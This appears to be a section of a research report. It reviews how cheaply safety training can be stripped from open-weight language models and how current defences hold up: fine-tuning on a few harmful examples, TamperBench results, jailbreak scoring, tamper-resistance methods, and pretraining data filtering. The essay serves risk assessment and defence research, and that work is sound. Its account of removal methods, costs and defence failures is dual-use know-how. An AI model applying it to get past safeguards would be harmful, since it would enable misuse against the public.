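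The music, film and software industries eventually found a more thorough solution by no longer handing over the valuable part. Music and films moved to streaming services, much software moved to online subscriptions, and many games now run an essential part of the program on the company's server. Anderson argues that copy protection stops being an issue once customers subscribe to software that runs elsewhere. As a result of this shift, the record companies and studios lost much of their power to the companies that ran the services, such as Apple, Spotify and Netflix.

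Hosted AI models follow the same pattern, and in one respect hosting protects a model better than streaming protects a film. A viewer can copy a film by recording the stream, but a user who saves every answer from a chatbot still does not have the model's weights.

The precedent is less encouraging about the people whom AI safeguards most need to stop. Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete with piracy through convenience and low prices instead of adding security, and streaming services succeeded largely by doing so. A media company does well if most of its customers pay, but convenience will not win over someone who wants a model's help with an attack. A 5% loss rate, which Sky could survive, would be a poor result for a safeguard against mass harm.

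### When delay is enough

Copy protection can be worth paying for even if it eventually fails. Many publishers of PC games use Denuvo, which makes a game hard to copy, and some remove it a few months after launch. The economist William Volckmann studied 86 games that used Denuvo and were released between 2014 and 2022. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that publishers lost about 20% of their revenue if pirates broke the protection in the first week, but 5% if it lasted six weeks. After twelve weeks, it made practically no difference whether the protection held, because most games were earning little by then, according to heise's *Games: Copy protection for games does not have to last long*.

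Volckmann had to estimate sales from user reviews and player counts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But he found that neither price nor popularity predicted how soon a game would be cracked, as TechSpot also notes. This makes it less likely that the games cracked early would have sold badly anyway.

How long the protection lasts is hard to predict. *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the first version of Denuvo lasted about a month in 2014 and its successor about a year and a half, but by 2017 pirates were again releasing games on the day they went on sale. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two people were actively breaking new versions, and most games stayed protected. Millions of people owned these games, but n, the number of people able and trying to break the protection, had fallen to almost zero. In December 2025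 a new group published and explained a way around Denuvo. Other people built on it, and in 2026 the protection on one major game lasted an hour.

A similar delay would help with AI if a stripped model became less dangerous while the safeguard held. Computer security is the most promising case, because defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Suppose they fixed 10% of the remaining flaws each month. A safeguard that lasted six months would then leave attackers with just over half of the original flaws to exploit.

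Real defenders may not manage that pace. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a surge of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, nicknamed "Black October". He reports that the teams who respond to such emergencies were under strain, and he expects the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. Extra months would help, but a short delay would leave much of the work unfinished.

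Delay helps less against dangers that do not fade. Mcmurchie gives biological weapons as an example of a capability that could be just as deadly in 2035 as today. Holding back a stripped model for six months would spare the world six months of exposure, but the danger afterwards would be the same unless someone had used the time to improve vaccines, detection or controls on materials.

Releases by other developers can also shorten the delay a safeguard provides. If a safeguard would hold for a year but a rival publishes an equally capable model with weaker protection after three months, attackers have to wait only three months.

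A game publisher knows when its copy protection has failed because pirates compete to announce it. Someone who removes a model's safeguards to carry out an attack has good reason to keep it secret, so defenders relying on those safeguards to delay attacks may not learn that the delay has ended.

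## What it costs to remove safety training

Removing a model's safety training has so far cost much less than $20,000. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals from Llama 3 70B, then one of the most capable models anyone could download, for less than $2.50 in rented computing time. By comparison, the home-based business that disabled monitoring software on diesel trucks charged up to $4,500 per truck.

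### Why so little has to change

Safety training is easy to remove mainly because it leaves most of what a model knows in place, so only the model's responses have to change. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) describe a 2023 experiment in which they fine-tuned two models on just ten harmful examples. Afterwards the models answered many other kinds of harmful request, including some for malware and bomb-making instructions, although the researchers had never trained them on those tasks. Ten examples could hardly have taught the models all that, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there.

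Studies of models' internals may help explain why safety training is easy to remove. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises studies in which safety training mainly altered the first few words of an answer, where a refusal normally begins, and depended on a small fraction of the model's neurons (its processing units). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such results come from selected models and don't prove that post-training leaves knowledge and reasoning untouched, or that safety is just a filter on top. The explanation may therefore be incomplete, but researchers have measured the low cost of removal directly.

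Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why refusals give way before other behaviour does. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the same force acts on both, but the softer spring stretches further. In the theory, a spring's stiffness stands for the amount of data behind a behaviour, so after a little further training

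amount of data × change in the behaviour it taught ≈ the same for both

If a developer used 10,000 times as much data for pretraining as for safety training, further training would change the behaviour learned in safety training roughly 10,000 times as much as the behaviour learned in pretraining.

In the experiments, fine-tuned models quickly reverted to roughly how they had behaved after pretraining, then changed far more slowly. Larger models and models with more pretraining data tended to revert more strongly. The derivation treats a model as a device for compressing its training data and assumes that the datasets are independent. Real datasets overlap, so the figure of 10,000 is at best a rough guide.

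### The difference in computing power

A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, nearly all of them weights) and D is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in the training text. For each token, producing an output takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

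Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on one million tokens, about as much text as several novels, takes 4.2 × 10^17. The model is the same size in both cases, so the ratio of operations equals the ratio of tokens, 15 million to one. If the original training cost $100 million, the fine-tuning would cost about $7 at the same price per operation.

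A million tokens are enough to remove refusals because removing them adds no new knowledge to the model. A million tokens of Finnish would also cost about $7, but they would not make a model fluent if it had never seen the language before.

### Costs in 2023 and 2024

The ten-example experiment used two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat. The researchers altered GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Henderson and colleagues contrast this price with the significant sums both companies had spent on adding the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several other early results, including the removal of safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat for under $200.

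By mid-2024, the cost for a model of that size had fallen to a few dollars. Volkov needed 45 minutes on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, to remove the safety training from Llama 3 70B with standard methods, and 30 minutes with newer ones. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and cost less than $0.50, or took one minute with the newer methods. Volkov estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The modified models did about as well as the originals on exam-style tests of general ability.

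The result was also easy to share, because a person could distribute a file of less than 100 megabytes, rather than a whole model, for others to add to their own copies. Within 20 days, somebody outside the laboratory had publicly released a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B without the safety training.

These prices cover chip rental but not the time and skill of the person doing the work, collecting suitable data, or failed attempts. Failed attempts add little, since forty tries at $2.50 would cost $100. Data might be a bigger obstacle, although Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how big.

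When removal costs a few dollars, copying saves users very little money. It matters more because it saves them from needing the skill.

Later models have not been noticeably harder to strip of their safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) repeated the ten-example test on three models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Afterwards, the smallest complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, and a 7-billion-parameter model complied with 72% to 79%, depending on the set of requests. The largest model's safeguards failed in the same way.

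### Scoring the answers

Counting refusals can make an attack look more useful than it is. Volkov acknowledges that the measure of harm in *Badllama 3* records whether a model tries to answer, so a model that replied with gibberish could score high. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe a clear case of this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. An earlier paper had reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

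Their alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 harmful requests and a method for grading the answers. A second AI model reads each answer and decides whether it is a refusal. It also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the method converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is then

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating for both qualities. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) / 2, or about 0.88.

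To check the grader, the researchers had five people rate 1,361 answers. The grader's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.077 on average and were only 0.012 too high overall. A simple search for refusal phrases, which some earlier studies had used, overstated harm by 0.484. The grading model's instructions, reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), require it to pick the higher rating when in doubt, but this does not seem to have inflated the scores much.

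The grader agreed less closely with people on harmful answers. Where people gave a rating above zero, the grader's average error was 0.196. These errors partly cancel out over hundreds of answers, but a difference of a few hundredths between the scores of two models stripped of safety training probably means little.

### TamperBench

Most studies of removal have used their own attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models and others were post-trained. Five were versions of a single Llama model with added defences against tampering.

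The team tried nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, two fine-tuned it on harmless text, and one altered its internal activity while it ran, without changing the weights. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the researchers made forty attempts with different settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, as a determined attacker could.

They also limited how much capability the model could lose. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. A model that started at 59% could fall to about 53%.

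When the researchers dropped the limit and looked for the highest StrongREJECT score regardless of capability, the resulting version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Such a model may answer every harmful request confidently and in detail, but anyone who followed its advice would probably fail. Models that lost at least 10% on MMLU-Pro usually lost at least as much on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions.

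Even with the limit in place, all 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, including the five with added defences. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defences, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

The score combines how often a model complies with how good its answers are, so a model could score 0.74 by answering every request with ratings of about 4 out of 5, or by answering about three quarters perfectly and refusing the rest. The separate ratings are available for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. Averaged over the malicious kinds of tampering, it refused about 10% of requests, and its answers rated about 4.8 out of 5 for both qualities, which gives a score of 0.85. The base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, also refused about 10% after the same tampering, so the safety training apparently no longer affected how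 often the model refused.

Sophisticated attacks worked only slightly better than simple ones. The most effective kind of tampering scored an average of 0.84 across the 21 models, while the two plain forms of fine-tuning on harmful examples scored 0.82 and 0.81.

A lower score after tampering did not always mean better protection. The smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often. The small model scored lower because it wrote worse answers. Post-training had no consistent effect. Post-trained Qwen models generally scored somewhat lower after tampering than their base versions, while post-trained Llama models scored higher, apparently because they had become better at following instructions of any kind.

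The exact figures also depend on the grader. StrongREJECT has a second grader, a small model that its developers trained to imitate the first. With that grader, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.76 instead of 0.85, but the broad pattern stayed the same.

#### Checks on larger models

The researchers ran a shorter test on two larger models, with thirty attempts for each kind of tampering. The table compares the highest scores with those of the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

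| Kind of tampering | Larger model | Score | 8-billion-parameter model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples | Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | Qwen3-8B | 0.81 |
| Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 |
| The kind with the highest average score | Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | Qwen3-8B | 0.89 |

These experiments covered only two models, and Hossain and colleagues call them preliminary. But the results show no sign that safety training is harder to remove from larger models. The higher scores may partly reflect better writing, as they did among the small models.

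### Harm from innocent fine-tuning

The two harmless kinds of fine-tuning in *TamperBench* also weakened safeguards, though much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after training on ordinary text from books, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. The 0.35 probably overstates what a typical developer would see, because *TamperBench* again kept the most harmful of forty attempts. A developer would choose the settings that worked best for the task, and might never test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

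Henderson and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023. Training on popular, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards of both models they tested, though less than training on harmful examples did.

Training a model on mathematics problems can break its guardrails, even though mathematics has little to do with refusing harmful requests. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the early adjustments mostly miss the weights behind the refusals, but that this is unstable, and that continued training drifts towards the changes that damage safety.

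Other researchers, whose work *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reviews, blame a few unusual examples in otherwise harmless data, which push the safety-relevant weights in the wrong direction. If they are right, a careful developer could find and remove those examples. But if the training process itself causes the damage, cleaning the data would not be enough, and the developer would have to retest the model's refusals after every round of fine-tuning.

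### Larger models and real harm

A high StrongREJECT score shows that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, but is little evidence of how dangerous the model is. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that researchers could publish the answers without creating a new hazard. A model that scores 0.9 after its safety training is removed may therefore be no more useful to a criminal than a search engine. Separate capability tests are needed to find out whether it could help with harder tasks.

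*TamperBench* limits how far a model's MMLU-Pro score can fall, but changes in that score did not track changes on a test of practical biology research skills. A model within the limit could therefore lose much of the ability that someone planning a biological attack would need, or keep all of it.

The largest open models of 2026 are also far bigger than any in these experiments. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July, and its announcement gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. That is 40 times the size of Llama 3 70B and 350 times the size of the largest models in the main part of *TamperBench*.

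By the 6 × N × D estimate, fine-tuning a model 40 times as large on the same text takes at most 40 times as much computation, which would raise the cost from $2.50 to $100. Many large models would need less because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Memory is a bigger difficulty. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and fine-tuning needs additional memory. One person would be enough to do the work, but fewer people could do it, because it requires renting a cluster and knowing how to run it. The bill could also be much higher than $100.

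Few tests of removal at this scale have been published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning. But in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests before releasing it.

Tests of circulating models that have been stripped of their safety training give some indirect evidence. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy West Point, reports on a pilot benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism. Ordinary models did poorly on it, and the stripped open-weight models had almost no guardrails left.

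For some uses of Kimi K3, an attacker may not need to remove the safety training. The British and American government testing bodies evaluated the model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), which does not report any attempt to remove its safeguards. Those safeguards did not stop the model from trying to write code that exploits software flaws or from attacking a simulated company network.

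## Attempts to build lasting safeguards into weights

Removing a model's safety training can cost less than a cup of coffee, so researchers have tried to make it more expensive, closer to the cost of removing a safeguard built into a refrigerator. They call this goal tamper resistance and measure it by how much further training or other interference a safeguard survives.

Makers of safes similarly rate a product by how many minutes it resists a burglar with tools. The rating is useful because a burglar has to leave before the guards arrive, but nobody interrupts someone working on a downloaded model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender acts only once, before release, while the attacker can examine the released model and then decide how long to train.

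### Two strategies

An attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still good at everything else, so a defence can try to prevent either. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences, most published since 2025, into these two strategies, which they named anchoring and self-destruction.

Twelve of the fifteen use anchoring, which tries to make harmful training ineffective. For example, RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful answers towards random noise, so that later training has little to build on. TAR simulates attacks while the developer is still training the model, and adjusts the weights so that the model would keep refusing after such an attack.

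Self-destruction defences let harmful training proceed but try to make it ruin the model. Banks similarly pack cash with dye that stains the notes if a thief forces the box open. SEAM sets up the weights so that training that improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that an attacker who undoes this training will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

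### Four templates

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far a model's output is from what the trainer wants. A defence changes what goes into that number. If θ stands for the model's weights, three losses matter:

- S(θ), the safety loss, is low when the model refuses harmful requests.
- C(θ), the capability loss, is low when the model does ordinary tasks well.
- H(θ), the harmful loss, is low when the model closely reproduces answers that fulfil harmful requests.

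A developer who wants a safe and useful model trains it to lower A(θ) = S(θ) + C(θ). An attacker trains it to lower H(θ) and hopes C(θ) stays low. Zloczower and colleagues found that the fifteen defences follow four templates, each of which builds on A and assumes something about the attacker.

The robust-basin template looks for weights that stay safe and useful even if somebody disturbs them:

[the largest value of A(θ + δ) for any δ in Δ] + λC(θ)

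Here δ is a change to the weights or to the model's internal activity, Δ is the range of changes the designer considered, and λ sets how much extra emphasis capability gets. The defences Vaccine and VAA work this way. They are designed for attackers whose changes stay inside Δ, but someone who trains for long enough can move the model out of that range.

RepNoise follows the information-removal template:

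A(θ) − βH(θ) + αP(θ; D)

D is a set of harmful examples. P is a penalty that stays high as long as the model's internal activity on those examples carries usable information. α and β set the strength of the two added terms. Because of the minus sign, training rewards the model for being bad at harmful answers. The assumed attacker is limited to the internal features the model had at release and does not train long enough to rebuild the missing ones.

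In the look-ahead template, the designer simulates an attack and judges the model by what comes out:

A(θ) + λR(θ′)

θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack that starts from θ and uses the examples in D. R is a penalty for whatever the designer does not want to find there, and λ sets its strength. TAR and a defence called Booster penalise a simulated attack that makes progress, so they are anchoring defences. CTRAP penalises an attacked model that is still useful, which makes it a self-destruction defence. The assumed attacker trains for about as long as the simulation, which in some defences is a single step.

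SEAM and SDD use the coupling trap:

A(θ) + Q(θ; D, E)

E is a set of ordinary tasks, and Q is low when a model that improved on the harmful examples in D would also get worse at E. The designer assumes that this trade-off will hold however the attacker trains the model.

All four have the same weakness. The extra loss terms shape the weights only while the developer controls training. An attacker who takes over training chooses the loss, and nothing in the file forces them to include the developer's terms.

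### Longer attacks

If that reasoning is right, a defence that holds early in an attack should weaken as the attack goes on. Zloczower and colleagues tested this with six defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning). These defences cover every template except information removal. The team applied each one to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked every combination at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs. They also ran 12 attacks on the same models without any defence.

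Each run made three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples. At 21 points during each run, the researchers measured harmfulness by StrongREJECT score and capability by the share of 600 ordinary test questions the model answered correctly.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release, with a mean rise of 0.372. In most runs the rise came during the first pass through the examples, as it did for the undefended models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest attack strength, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

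The count of 72 out of 72 can mislead because it includes rises as small as 0.022. The clearest exception was VAA on a model called Zephyr, where harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any strength. But the defense also made Zephyr less accurate. Before any attack, the defended version answered 42.5% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version.

Some attackers would also have ended up with a damaged model. When the team attacked VAA on Qwen3-8B at the highest strength, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing would score on four-option questions. A self-destruction defence should have this effect, but VAA's designers intended it as an anchoring defence. CTRAP is meant to destroy the attacked model, but on Zephyr capability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%, while harmfulness rose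 from 0.028 to 0.521. With Vaccine on Llama-2, the attack raised capability from 45.1% to 53.7%.

The team did each run only once, so small differences between defences may be due to chance. VAA might also have failed on Zephyr if the team had continued the longest attack.

Developers of defences tend to report much better results than outside testers do. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have found resistance to only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier tests of RepNoise and TAR in which even routine changes, such as repeating the attack with a different random seed, overturned the developers' conclusions.

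### Stronger attacks and simpler ones

Hossain and colleagues tuned the attacks in *TamperBench* more thoroughly, keeping the best of forty attempts. Of the five defended Llama models, all from the defences' own developers, only TAR noticeably lowered the worst-case harmfulness score, by 0.12. But few people would choose to use the TAR model, because even before tampering it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

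The team then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three 8-billion-parameter models. On both post-trained models, Booster, SDD and two other defences left average harmfulness after the malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two more defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

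The defences did better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR to resist a much shorter attack in which only a few of the examples were harmful. Booster then reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. The version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These gains could help a company whose training data accidentally contains some harmful material. Under the full-strength attack, however, every score was 0.82 or higher.

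A model defended against fine-tuning can still be vulnerable to simpler attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such defences, TAR and SEAM, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used three sets of harmful requests and two well-known methods of getting round refusals without further training. Without an attack, the SEAM model complied with at most 2% of requests. Under the more effective method it complied with 73% to 96%, not far below the 85% to 97% for a model without SEAM. TAR held up better, with rates of 26% to 62%.

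In these rates, a request counts as answered if any of 96 attack variants succeeded, so a single attempt would usually do worse. But ten variants, chosen on a separate set of requests, achieved 85% of the full effect on average. Kuo and colleagues also propose including the more effective method in the defence's training. Developers can add this to existing defences. It reduced the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%, so many of them still worked.

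Defeating SEAM's protection took much less effort than its designers had prepared for. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from pretraining, which the defences leave in place and an attacker can reach in several ways.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some of the models they left out documents related to biological weapons. They worked with proxy knowledge, meaning facts close to the dangerous subject but fairly harmless in themselves.

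Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for listed keywords, and about 92% of documents contained too few to need another look. A small AI model could then read the rest and identify those that were really about the unwanted subject. In the strict version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged. In the looser version, they used the second stage on the data for the final part of training, which roughly halved the share of documents removed there, from 9.4% to 5.0%.

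The reading stage added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge. They did no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests, in which a model could not compare the possible answers.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the filtered subject. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the full length of the attack and more than ten times what the best defences added after pretraining had withstood. Another attack, which altered the models' internal activity, worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on the harder test, so the team suspected that the models had learned tricks for guessing.

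Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless article can contain a few dangerous sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of only about thirty.

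In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the discarded documents to make models worse at predicting medical text, by adjusting the weights in the opposite direction from normal at regular intervals during pretraining. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to match a model trained on unfiltered data. A model with about a billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from a factor of three in the smallest model to a factor of twenty in the largest, with little damage to general ability.

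A factor of twenty is a large improvement, but two million tokens is only about a dozen novels. Training a billion-parameter model on that much text would cost about 20 cents at the price per operation used in the earlier $7 example.

Filtering alone therefore lasted for 0.1 million tokens in one study and about 300 million in another. The models differed in size and subject, and the tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues asked models questions. No single figure describes how long a filter lasts, so the larger one can't be assumed to apply to every model.

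Filtering has also influenced the goals of researchers who work on finished models. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that earlier defences mainly preserve refusals or general safety. It instead examines whether a released model can still learn a particular forbidden skill from new data.

### Why missing knowledge lasts longer

Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge to it, so an attacker has to teach it any knowledge it lacks. A few examples can train a model to answer questions about viruses, but they cannot contain everything it would need to know to answer them well.

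O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on text unrelated to biology to distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. A defence added after pretraining, which scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working. The text could not have taught the model the dangerous facts, so the model must have still contained them. The scores of models pretrained on filtered data did not change.

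Rathi and Radford also compared how quickly models recover knowledge after filtering and after unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The unlearned model started out worse at medical text than the filtered ones, but it improved steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. At the largest model size, undoing the unlearning took one thirteenth as many tokens as undoing the most thorough filter. This suggests that the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge.

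O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods by adding documents with deliberately wrong biology to the final part of training. They expected this to make the knowledge even harder to recover, but the documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps because any text about biology helped the models guess.

This explanation also suggests that filtering won't help with tendencies that don't depend on precise facts, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. Knowledge of a particular laboratory technique, by contrast, comes from a small number of documents that a developer can hope to find. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. Filtering is therefore better at limiting a model's knowledge than its behavior, and a model trained on filtered data still needs safety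 training.

Data filtering and refusal training can work together. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, and the version with the most thorough filter refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model. It did not become noticeably more likely to refuse other questions.

### What a filter leaves open

A model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers and gave the models a summary containing the answer to each. The models trained on filtered data did well. Scrambling the models' internal activity on the subject prevented them from using the summaries, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

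That loophole may be less serious than it looks, because a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model. A model that knows nothing about a subject may also be bad at searching for it, just as novices are worse than experts at finding technical answers online. Casper and colleagues consider this plausible but know of no direct test in large models.

Partial filtering of training data may achieve very little. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, it reused a filter for hazardous material from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. After the team removed the refusals from both models, the two performed about equally well on biology.

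The comparison was not controlled, since the two models also differed in other ways. Still, the result is not surprising, because half the dataset remained and a capable model may need to see a fact only a few times. Wallace and colleagues also conclude, more reassuringly, that an attacker may not gain much by restoring the missing biology data. But if the data makes so little difference, leaving it out does not offer much protection either.

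Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which capabilities, so a developer who filters training data may remove the obvious documents and leave others that teach the same skill. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, including many harmless documents, and a vaccine researcher might notice the loss even if general tests don't detect it. Because filtering has to happen before pretraining, it can't be applied to models that are already public.

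### Whether a higher price is enough

Supporters of these methods can reply that a defence only has to make removal expensive enough. Casper and colleagues accept that standard but doubt that current defences meet it. They point out that even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 in computing time. They also trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in words, in five sizes with viral proteins left out of the training data. The filtering clearly weakened the models' performance on viral proteins and barely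 affected their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models. If undoing a filter took the same number of tokens in both, the cost would rise from about $50 to about $20,000. A larger model might need more or fewer tokens, so the true cost could be quite different.

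A price of $20,000 would deter most individuals but not a criminal group or a government, and once one of them had paid it, others could copy the result.

Suitable training text may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost, and they put more hope in the difficulty of collecting good data. The research collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, including related datasets and tests, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help.

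The difficulty of compiling a training dataset is the most convincing part of the defenders' case, because it most hinders the people who would gain most from a model's help. Someone who knows enough to compile reliable training data on making a weapon has less need of the model, while a novice cannot tell good material from bad. But a dataset is as easy to copy as a set of weights, so one expert who published it would remove the obstacle for everyone. In some fields the obstacle does not exist. Most of the relevant protein sequences, for example, are already public.

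Restricting access to data that is not yet public could help. In the protein experiments, leaving out one group of viruses mostly affected performance on that group, and the models did not readily make up for it by learning from other groups. A filter might therefore last much longer if the institutions that hold the most dangerous data also controlled who could obtain it. The protection would then depend on those institutions as well as on the weights.

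Delay is most useful in computer security, but filtering may be hardest to use there because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Filtering has worked best so far in biology, where a few months' delay is less useful and the scarcity of good data matters more.

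## What a model without safeguards can do

The danger of removing a model's refusals depends on how much the model adds to what a would-be attacker already has. If the modified model could tell the attacker only what a library or a search engine already offers, it would hardly matter that the removal cost a few dollars.

### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) put a number on the knowledge that refusals hold back. They measured a model's accuracy, which is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that it gets right, and its compliance, which is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The product of the two is what they call effective dangerous capability:

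effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

This figure is zero for a knowledgeable model that always refuses and for a model that answers everything wrongly. The safety gap is the figure after someone removes the safeguards minus the figure before.

The largest model in the study, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, got about 85% of the biology questions right. Suppose it complied with 5% of dangerous requests before the removal and 95% afterwards, which is roughly the range that the researchers give for the Llama family. Its safety gap would be

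(0.85 × 0.95) − (0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77

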